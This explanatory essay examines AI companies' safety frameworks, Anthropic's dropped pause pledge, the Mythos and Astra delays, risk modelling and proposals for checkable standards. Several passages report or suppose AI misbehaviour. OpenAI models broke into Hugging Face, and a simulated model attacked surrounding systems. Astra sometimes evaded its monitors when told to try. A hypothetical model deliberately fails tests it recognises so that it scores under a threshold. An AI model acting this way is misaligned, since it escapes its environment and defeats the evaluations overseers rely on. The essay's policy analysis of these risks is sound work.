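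This is a good argument for the new policy, but also against self-regulation, because a company that judges itself has more reason to judge leniently when the penalty is harsher. Karnofsky would remove the penalty so that the company can measure honestly. Gallagher cites the same pressure but wants independent verification and standards that the companies don't write. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and he doesn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

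The change may not have broken a promise, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. METR's original outline also let a company continue if its rivals raced ahead, as long as it told its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky thinks that such an announcement would now cause little alarm, and that a planned revision is better than using the exception at the last moment. A planned revision also spares Anthropic from having to call its own work unsafe.

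Karnofsky admits that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had firmly committed to pause. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Formally, Anthropic rewrote the promise, but someone who joined or supported the company because of that promise may not care much whether it was rewritten or broken.

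The decision still hurt Anthropic's reputation nine months later. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, and the organisers cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, and the most detailed comparison of 2026 had ranked it first.

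### The AI Safety Index

That comparison was the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

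| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

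The institute isn't a neutral judge. It has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its worries, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. One reviewer founded Encode, whose general counsel criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The grades therefore partly measure how far a company agrees with the institute and cooperates with it. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

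The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' opinions, but the finding about weakened pledges relies on them much less, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. SaferAI had found similar loosening at Google DeepMind.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But none offered to go first, and as the Future of Life Institute points out, all of them wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms others could verify.

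### When companies did hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own software. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and could write programs to exploit them. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards.

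Anthropic therefore went about two months without selling its best model to the general public. The cost isn't known, and the publicity may have made up for some of it. Epoch AI, a research group, judged Mythos to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A company with a lead like that can wait two months more easily than one with a competitor close behind.

Anthropic seems to have restricted Mythos by choice, but within days of Fable 5's later launch, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend that model, citing national security. The department used export controls, which are a rather blunt way to regulate AI safety.

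In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier company agreed to slow one of its own models because of cyber risks.

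OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI paused some work on Astra, but not all of it, and whether this was the halt it had promised is debatable. Its framework requires it to halt development until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule would let OpenAI end the halt by writing the safeguards down, although another part of the framework requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

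OpenAI did publish evidence that the safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts to get prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try.

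The Astra delay is evidence against Karnofsky's view that no company would slow down because of a policy like this, though whether a few weeks is significant is debatable. The breach may also have contributed more to the delay than the framework did. Either way, OpenAI set the standard, ran most of the tests and decided that Astra had passed.

Anthropic held back again on 30 November, twelve days after the Center for AI Safety's statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. No regulator had ordered it, and Anthropic can end it when it chooses.

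Anthropic may lose some of its lead because of the delay, depending on what its competitors do. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than a tenth of the delay itself. This is presumably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work will continue. The estimate supports Anthropic's claim that one company achieves little by pausing alone. But it covers only the time gained, and six weeks of security work could still be valuable if it prevents a theft or an accident.

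### Can a company rewrite a promise honestly?

A company that wrote its rules in 2023 was guessing about models that didn't exist yet, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic raised the maximum interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. It had found, plausibly from experience, that the shorter interval forced teams to test often instead of developing better tests.

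A change in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models in the same month that it began applying that level of safeguards. Under the narrower standard, Anthropic no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. This may well be right, but a company that couldn't meet the original standard might have made the same change at the same time.

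Outsiders can learn little about a company's motives from one loosening of its safety rules, but much more from several in a row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest company loosens its rules in half of its revisions and a self-serving one does so in 90%. If an observer initially considers the two equally likely, the chance that the company is self-serving rises to 64% after one loosening and 91% after four in a row. Real revisions are harder to classify because they often loosen some rules while tightening others. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

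The timing of a policy change is another clue to a company's intentions. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's new policy in February 2025, a year before the company adopted it, and Anthropic made the change before it had to pause. OpenAI clarified its misalignment rule in the same report that announced the model the rule might have delayed. A company can make its intentions clearer by explaining a change before it knows which model will benefit.

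Outsiders also need to see exactly what changed. Anthropic publicly lists the versions of its policy and provides marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions, but not for version 3.0, which removed the pause. It did explain that change at length.

It helps if the company replaces the old promise with something outsiders can check. Anthropic now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals on which it will grade its own progress. It must get a risk report reviewed externally only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply and chooses the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. Karnofsky hopes to have regular reviews sooner than the policy requires. If they happen, reviewers with access to the full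 test results could judge whether the biological evidence was as ambiguous as Anthropic said when it gave up the pause.

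## How would a standard make companies find and measure their risks?

A standard would have to make companies look for dangers they haven't yet thought of, work out how each one could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how bad the harm would be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already calls for most of this, but it lets a company give its estimate as a single word such as "moderate". Stricter wording could fix that. A harder problem is that many tests of AI models measure risk poorly, and the companies usually choose the tests.

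Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI set out the fullest scheme so far in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). SaferAI later based its grades for companies' safety frameworks on this scheme.

### Looking for hazards

Under the SaferAI scheme, a developer begins with published lists of AI risks. It may leave a risk out only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must record its reasons. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies with frameworks monitored only two to four types of risk, and that most didn't explain why they had left others out. Cohere, which did explain some of its choices, excluded nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it considered research on these dangers immature. Under the SaferAI scheme, immature research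 would be a reason to keep a risk on the list, since scientists can't yet agree that it is negligible.

A list of known risks will miss dangers that nobody has noticed, so the scheme also requires open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model freely instead of looking for particular kinds of harm. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can read very long documents. A company might have judged the risk of biological weapons by what its model learned in training. If a user can give the model scientific papers, it can help with things it never learned, and the original assessment no longer holds. Outside testers should take part, and the company should promise not to suppress what they find, a promise none of the twelve companies had made.

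Older industries search for risks more systematically. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a process part by part and ask what would happen if there were "no", "more" or "less" of something, such as coolant. A team at an AI company could ask what would happen if a model had more attempts at a task, more tools, or no human approving its actions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that engineers developed such methods for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour, which general-purpose models lack. They also find that company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less attention to how people deploy it. A model that can write attack code, for example, is more dangerous if it has internet access and nobody monitors it.

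### From an ability to a harm

Risk modelling means working out, step by step, how a model's capabilities could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers do similar work with event trees, which start with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follow what could happen next, and fault trees, which start with a disaster and work back to its possible causes. Two AI companies have published something similar. Meta describes attack scenarios, and xAI lists five steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon. But no company has published how likely or how severe it thinks its scenarios are.

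Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one they estimated four quantities, which combine roughly like this:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per attack

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help criminals sabotage an electricity supplier and cause $1 billion of damage. All the numbers are invented. The model has solved 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles described in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). The company asks security experts what difference a model with that score would make to such an attack.

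| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of getting into the office network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of moving from there to the control systems | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of avoiding detection | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of then causing lasting damage | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of at least one successful attack in a year** | **1%** | **4%** |

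An attempt succeeds only if the attackers complete every step, so the experts multiply the four chances. Without AI, this gives 0.05% per attempt. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 attempts a year, that is about 1%. With the model, there are 36 attempts a year, each with a 0.11% chance, and the yearly chance rises to about 4%. The extra attempts alone would have raised it to 1.8%, and a test of hacking skill doesn't directly measure the number of attempts.

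### How much risk is too much?

The company can't tell whether 4% is acceptable until somebody has set a risk tolerance. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Regulators set these limits, and Campos and colleagues think regulators should do the same for AI, through a democratic process. Until that happens, Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish its own risk tolerance.

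They would eventually like every tolerance to combine a probability with a measured severity. Where severity is hard to measure, a company can describe a scenario and set a limit on its probability. Only to illustrate the form, they give the example of a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

In the invented example, suppose the model may add no more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of the $1 billion attack. It adds 3 points, so the company needs safeguards. The Cybench score is its risk indicator. It also needs a control indicator, such as the share of harmful requests that get past the safeguards. If the added risk falls in proportion to that share, the company can let through at most a third of such requests. Once it has fixed any two of the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards,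 the third follows. (The standard would also have to say what happens if the safeguards aren't strong enough.)

Companies rarely give numbers that would allow this calculation. OpenAI does set a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model crosses if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. But eight of the twelve frameworks had almost no numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities, and none set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of jailbreaks. Ten paid little or no attention to changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled, which can raise the risk from a model even if the model stays the same.

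A tolerance for each company also doesn't limit the total risk. If five companies each add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack, that chance rises by about 5 points. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so somebody would have to divide it among the companies.

### How sure are the estimates?

The weakest part of the calculation is converting a test score into the chance that an attack succeeds. For one of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study with nine cybersecurity experts, who made estimates separately, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of completing each step. They also disagreed more as the test tasks became harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable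 models.

To cover the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts mostly agreed with the human ones about probabilities, but they estimated a lower total risk, and with more confidence. A company that relied on them would probably judge its models safer than human experts would, perhaps wrongly. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the AI systems of the time already increased the expected damage.

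Monte Carlo simulation shows how much such disagreements affect the result. A computer picks a random value from each expert's range, does the multiplication, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. In the invented example, suppose the experts agree on the number of attempts but not on how much the model helps with the first two steps. If it doesn't help with them, the chance of an attack is 1.8%. If it raises their probabilities to 40% and 20%, the chance is 7%. The added risk is therefore between 0.8 and 6 percentage points, and the tolerance is 1 point. A company that could choose its estimate from this range could justify either releasing the model or holding it back. A standard would have to specify in advance how to compare the range with the tolerance, for example by requiring that 95% of the simulated results fall below it.

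### What the existing documents require

None of the main documents on AI risk goes this far. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Also in 2023, ISO and its sister organisation IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk. The table mostly follows the account by Ziosi and colleagues. Ziosi also helped to write the EU code.

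| Document | Finding risks | Measuring risks |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile | Describe the system's purpose and its effects on individuals, communities and society; the profile adds misuse | Measure repeatedly; the profile relies on model tests and on monitoring after release |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Define the organisation's role and its objectives, such as accountability | Assess risk by a method the organisation chooses |
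| ISO/IEC 23894 | Look for sources of risk, possible events and their consequences, using incident reports and expert interviews | Analyse the consequences, and check that safeguards work in practice |
| EU code, safety chapter | Follow a structured process, consider a fixed list of severe risks, and write scenarios | Run state-of-the-art tests, model each risk, and estimate its probability and severity |

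The NIST framework and the two ISO standards were written mainly for narrower AI systems, such as software that screens loan applications. A company can fairly easily list the intended uses of such software, but can hardly do so for a model that millions of people use for whatever they like. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), standards of this kind offer well-developed terms and practices but change less often than companies' safety frameworks.

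The EU code is closest to the SaferAI scheme. Its fixed list of risks includes weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control, so a company that signs can't leave these out the way Cohere left out nuclear weapons. The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A company must complete the whole process before it puts a model on the market, and run lighter tests at other points in the model's life. It must also show the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes a badly designed test harder to hide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the code to improve safety meaningfully if enough companies adopt it.

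All of these documents let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU code limits this choice somewhat by requiring a company to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and to allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. But the company can define the tiers entirely by what a model can do, without saying how much harm it would accept. It can also estimate probability and severity in words, so two companies could rate the same risk "moderate" and "critical" and both comply with the code. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes how companies therefore use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare their tests for biological risk.

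### A good process or a low risk

An organisation can get a certificate for meeting ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the organisation is managed, not how dangerous its models are. Suppose two certified companies each keep a list of risks, review it every quarter and have a senior manager sign off each release, but only one has a model that can write working attack code. That model may be far more dangerous than the other company's, but an auditor who checked only the process would have no reason to treat the companies differently.

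A standard can fail by checking that companies have safety procedures without checking that the procedures work. The chemical industry made this mistake when it added outside certification to Responsible Care, its self-regulation program, and saw no discernible effect on emissions. SaferAI's grades have the same limitation. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for having thresholds even if it had set them too high to identify a dangerous model in time.

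To show that the risk is low, a company would need something like a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In the electricity example, the company would have to publish the table, explain each number and show that the result is within the tolerance. An auditor could then question the 15% as well as check that somebody had signed the form.

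Process rules are still useful where nobody can measure the result. A company that never looks for unknown hazards will rarely find any, and an auditor can easily check whether it looked. But a standard with only process rules would let a company pass without knowing how dangerous its model is.

### What a test score leaves out

Cybench has only 40 tasks. Even if they were a fair sample of hacking work, a model that can do 60% of such work could score anywhere from about 45% to 75% by chance. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can also shift a model's results. If a company set its threshold at exactly 60%, whether a model crossed it would sometimes depend on luck.

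A larger test would reduce the effect of chance on the results but might still measure the wrong thing. A hacking puzzle has a definite answer and nobody defending the system, whereas real attackers work towards vaguer goals in networks whose owners may notice them. Puzzle results could therefore overstate or understate how useful a model is to criminals. For example, a model that is bad at puzzles could still be very useful for writing convincing emails to a victim's staff. BountyBench, the other test that Murray and colleagues used, is more realistic because it imitates the programmes in which companies pay people to find flaws in their software.

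Studies with people come closer to the real question. In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helps. These studies are slow and expensive, and those involving weapons can be a security risk. Their results can also be ambiguous, as they were in Anthropic's long biology trial. Better tests need research, and companies had published little of it by mid-2024. Only 9 of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were mainly about testing for dangerous abilities.

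### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined models' results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability, then compared it with the same models' results on well-known safety tests. Many of the safety results closely tracked general ability, including results on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore announce progress on safety after simply training a bigger model.

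The improvement might still be real, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in a hospital. But the company would have achieved it anyway, because customers also want fewer mistakes. The same increase in ability also makes the model more useful to people who want to build weapons, and the safety score doesn't show that.

Ren and others later designed a test that avoids the problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) finds out what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure, which separates lying from ignorance. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. xAI's limit on lying used this test, so at least the measure was fairly good.

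A standard could require companies to compare each safety score with those of other models of similar general ability. The comparison wouldn't always give a clear answer because, as Delaney and colleagues note, there is no sharp boundary between safety research and research on ability.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is in a safety test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Both did better when the transcripts showed a model carrying out tasks instead of just chatting, and tests that involve carrying out tasks matter most for cyberattacks.

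This study measured only whether models recognise tests, not whether they cheat on them. But a model that did both could score below a threshold that its true ability exceeds. If it could solve 70% of hacking tasks, but recognised 40% of those as tests and deliberately failed half of the ones it recognised, it would score 56%. A company with a threshold of 60% would treat it as safe.

The EU code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being tested as a possible source of risk. It suggests that companies inspect in detail what a model did during a test and use techniques that measure whether it can evade oversight. Neither method is a complete solution, because a model's output may not show why it acted as it did. The code's safety margin should also cover errors that occur when a model detects a test, but nobody knows how large a margin would be enough.

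### Disasters that haven't happened yet

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a disaster has less than a 1% chance of happening each year, you would need about 300 years without one, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

Engineers get around this by estimating each step separately. Criminals rarely sabotage an electricity supplier, but they often break into office networks, so there is plenty of data on the first step. However, errors in the estimates multiply. If each of the four estimates is double the true value, the result is 16 times the true value. For loss of control, there may be no step with useful data.

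AI incident databases help only a little. Ziosi and colleagues note that many of them depend on voluntary reports, so they probably contain the incidents that attracted the most attention, which may not be the most likely or the most serious. There is also little evidence on safeguards, because many are too new to have a record. Near misses could provide more data, and the EU code directs companies to consider them. For example, OpenAI's models did limited damage when they broke into Hugging Face, but the breach was good evidence of what such models can do outside a test.

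### Who chooses the test?

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose tests that make the model look safe. It can do this without falsifying anything, by picking a test that the model can't yet pass or letting the model try each task only once. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts will probably fail a single try, but a criminal who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Ziosi and colleagues report that tests often give models less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have.

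SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for explaining how it would draw out a model's full ability, and gave five other companies zero. Engineers at those five companies presumably know how to do this, because they do it when the company advertises a model. A standard could require a company to put as much effort into its safety tests as into its marketing. Campos and colleagues ask for a stricter requirement, that the company try as hard as an attacker would.

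Companies also decide when they have tested enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that choosing what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing affects how safe a model is, and that companies don't have to disclose these decisions as choices. The paper proposes a public classification of such decisions, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. A company could still choose an easy test, but it would have to disclose that it had done so.

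Companies could also do most of this work earlier. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer can build its risk models and set its thresholds before the final training run. That would save time later and make it harder for the company to choose a threshold to suit its model's score, which it wouldn't know yet.

### Is a doubtful number better than none?

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, objects to treating AI's harms mainly as risks to manage. Risk regulation works best for harms that people can count and works poorly for others, such as a loss of dignity. It also tends to assume that society will use the technology and need only limit its side effects.

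The harm from the $1 billion attack is easy to put in a table. But if a model unfairly rejects 10,000 job applicants, the financial loss may be small, and a dollar figure would hardly reflect the injustice. Ziosi and colleagues also accept that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to express as risk estimates. Even among severe dangers, companies may concentrate on those that are convenient to test for. Cohere, for example, excluded some risks on the grounds that the research was too immature, which is what Kaminski worries about.

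In reply to the narrower objection that the numbers are too uncertain to be useful, Murray and colleagues argue that detailed figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. A critic of the electricity example could accept everything except the 15% chance of reaching the control systems, and produce evidence that it should be 11%. A company's statement that the risk is "moderate" would give the critic little specific to dispute. A company that refuses to give a number is still making a judgement, because releasing a model means accepting some level of risk, whether or not the company has worked out what that level is.

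This reply works for cyberattacks, but not for the harms to job applicants. For harms like those, Kaminski suggests other tools, including liability and rules on how companies design their systems. A standard for measuring severe risks wouldn't prevent a legislature from using them. Even for cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions yet. A standard could reasonably require companies to publish such estimates now, but not allow them to release a model just because its estimate is below the limit until there is better evidence.

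## How would a standard make companies act on what they measure?

A standard would attach a consequence to each measurement. If a model's risk indicator, such as its score on a hacking test, reached a set level, the company's safeguards would have to reach a matching level on a control indicator. If the safeguards fell short, the company would have to stop developing or deploying the model until they reached that level. AI companies already promise something like this, but usually in terms so vague that they can decide later what the promise requires. They can also change the levels on their own, which a standard would have to prevent while still allowing the levels to be updated.

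### How the loop works

Food companies already work this way. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the rules the US Department of Agriculture issued for meat and poultry plants in 1996, partly because inspectors had trouble detecting bacteria by looking at and smelling carcasses. Each company identifies the points in its process where it can control contamination, sets a limit for each (a minimum cooking temperature, for example) and checks it on a schedule. If a batch misses the limit, the company must find and remove the cause, take steps to prevent a repeat and keep the affected food off the market. Government inspectors can read the company's records and take their own samples.

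Campos and colleagues propose a similar loop for AI. In their fictional example, a company whose model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench must protect the model to a specified level of security, to keep the risk of $500 million of damage below 1% a year. A dangerous model may also need controls that limit how often users get round its safeguards.

The required control gets stricter as the model gets more capable. In the earlier example of an attack on an electricity supplier, a model that scored 60% needed safeguards that let through at most a third of harmful requests. If a model that scored 80% added twice as much risk, it would need safeguards that let through at most a sixth.

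At some score, no available safeguard will be good enough. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist for the worst risks, so often a company can adjust only how capable its model is. In early 2025 they knew of no method that could give strong assurance that a model capable of serious harm wouldn't cause it. For loss of control, then, a company following the loop might have to stop.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), "if-then commitments" of this kind are a key part of companies' safety frameworks. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a threshold. A standard therefore has to specify what a company must do when its tests are inconclusive.

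### One rule, written twice

Here is an invented rule in the style of a company framework, using phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in real ones:

> If a model gives meaningful uplift to cyberattackers, we will apply further safeguards as appropriate, and may consider pausing deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

A standard could put it like this:

> If a model solves at least 50% of the tasks in the specified hacking test, with 20 attempts at each task, only the company's safety team may use it. This restriction lasts until outside testers have made 100 attempts to get prohibited help from the model and succeeded in no more than 25. The rule applies to every model, whatever its purpose. An inconclusive hacking test counts as 50%. If the company has not met the 25-success limit within 30 days, it must stop training more capable models until it does.

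| Dispute | Loose version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached the threshold? | Depends on what "meaningful" means | Yes, if it solves half the tasks or the test is inconclusive |
| Does the rule cover a model built for coding? | The company decides | Yes |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | The company decides what is "appropriate" | Yes, if no more than 25 of 100 attempts succeed |
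| Can other staff use the model in the meantime? | Not covered | No |
| Must the company stop? | It "may consider" pausing | Yes: no release until it passes, and no training of more capable models after 30 days |

xAI and OpenAI have both had disputes of this kind, over a limit on lying and a safeguard against misalignment. The checkable version doesn't settle whether 25 is the right number or whether the hacking test measures anything useful. But people can argue about those questions before the company has a finished model to sell.

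Companies' existing frameworks would settle few of these disputes. None of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded had a measurable target for safeguards against misuse. No company scored more than 50% for its commitment to halt development if its safeguards fell short, and eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest level of danger but didn't address whether it would withdraw a model it had already released. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so Meta might not have to stop if a rival had already released something equally dangerous.

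### Margins and deadlines

The invented rule takes effect at 50%, although the risk estimate was for a model that scores 60%, because scores can rise between tests. If they rise by 5 points a month during training and the company tests every two months, a model could gain 10 points between tests. Without a 10-point margin, the model could pass 60% before the company noticed.

Companies can often predict roughly how a model will score by using scaling laws, which are statistical patterns linking a model's ability to the computing power used to train it. This lets them prepare the safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing a model's abilities with predictions the company made before training. An unexpected ability may itself be a reason to halt.

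The limit on successful attacks also needs a margin. Safeguards that let through a third of harmful requests on average would let through 25 or fewer out of 100 in about 5% of tests by luck. If the company could repeat the test ten times and report only the best result, its chance of passing would rise to about 40%. So the company should have to report every test, and should be allowed to repeat one only after changing the safeguards. Manheim and colleagues also object to companies fixing failures one at a time until a model passes. They want auditors to report the original failure even if the company has fixed it.

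A deadline works only if the standard also specifies what happens when a company misses it. Otherwise the company can keep saying it is working toward a safeguard while people use the model without it.

### Who can stop a release?

Someone in the company has to apply the rule, and in most companies the person who makes the final decision also wants to launch the model. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, but the company's leaders could decide without it, and a board committee could reverse their decision. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive approved training and release decisions together. Eight companies scored zero on whether an executive was in charge of risk management.

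Campos and colleagues would make a senior manager the "owner" of each risk, and have a separate chief risk officer advise and challenge the managers. This makes clear who is responsible, but an adviser can't stop a launch. Manheim and colleagues point to crewed spaceflight, where managers gave lower-ranking decision-makers more power to veto when they noticed a problem. The US Navy's submarine safety system, described earlier, includes a similar veto.

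A standard could require each company to name one person who can stop a release and whose pay doesn't depend on the release. That person would need protection from dismissal, and a chief executive who overruled them should have to tell the regulator and the board at once. Resuming a release should be harder than stopping it, because a mistaken pause costs the company some money, while a mistaken release may be impossible to undo.

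### After the release

Safeguards that pass in testing can fail later. If users shared a new jailbreak that raised the success rate from 25% to 40%, the rate would exceed the limit of one third, and the company would have to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The company would have to keep measuring to notice the change, and Campos and colleagues suggest counting the jailbroken conversations each month. A company can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, and Manheim and colleagues note that further training can remove a model's safeguards. A model with published weights would therefore have to meet the risk tolerance without any safeguards.

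Incidents can also be used to check the original estimates. Suppose a company expected criminals to use its model in one successful break-in a year, but there were four in the first three months. If the estimate was right and the break-ins were unrelated, the chance of this was about 1 in 7,500. The estimate is almost certainly wrong, so any threshold based on it needs to change too, including for models that haven't been involved in any incidents.

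Companies have promised little of this. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework listed what the company would monitor after release, including attempted misuse and repeated tests of its safeguards. The September 2025 version refers only to "post-market monitoring". The earlier version also committed the company to updating its safety case, while under the newer one it "may" do so. Meta made the strongest commitment to feeding newly discovered risks back into its assessments, but it applied only if a model could carry out a whole attack scenario.

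### A log of every change

Outsiders need to know when a company changes its rules. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified the changes. Companies gave some account of the revisions containing 392 significant changes, but did not clearly identify 64% of those changes. For about half of these, the company named the general type of commitment but not what happened to it. Companies did not mention the other half, which made up 30% of the 392.

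Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Anthropic explained at length why it gave up its promise to pause, but did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

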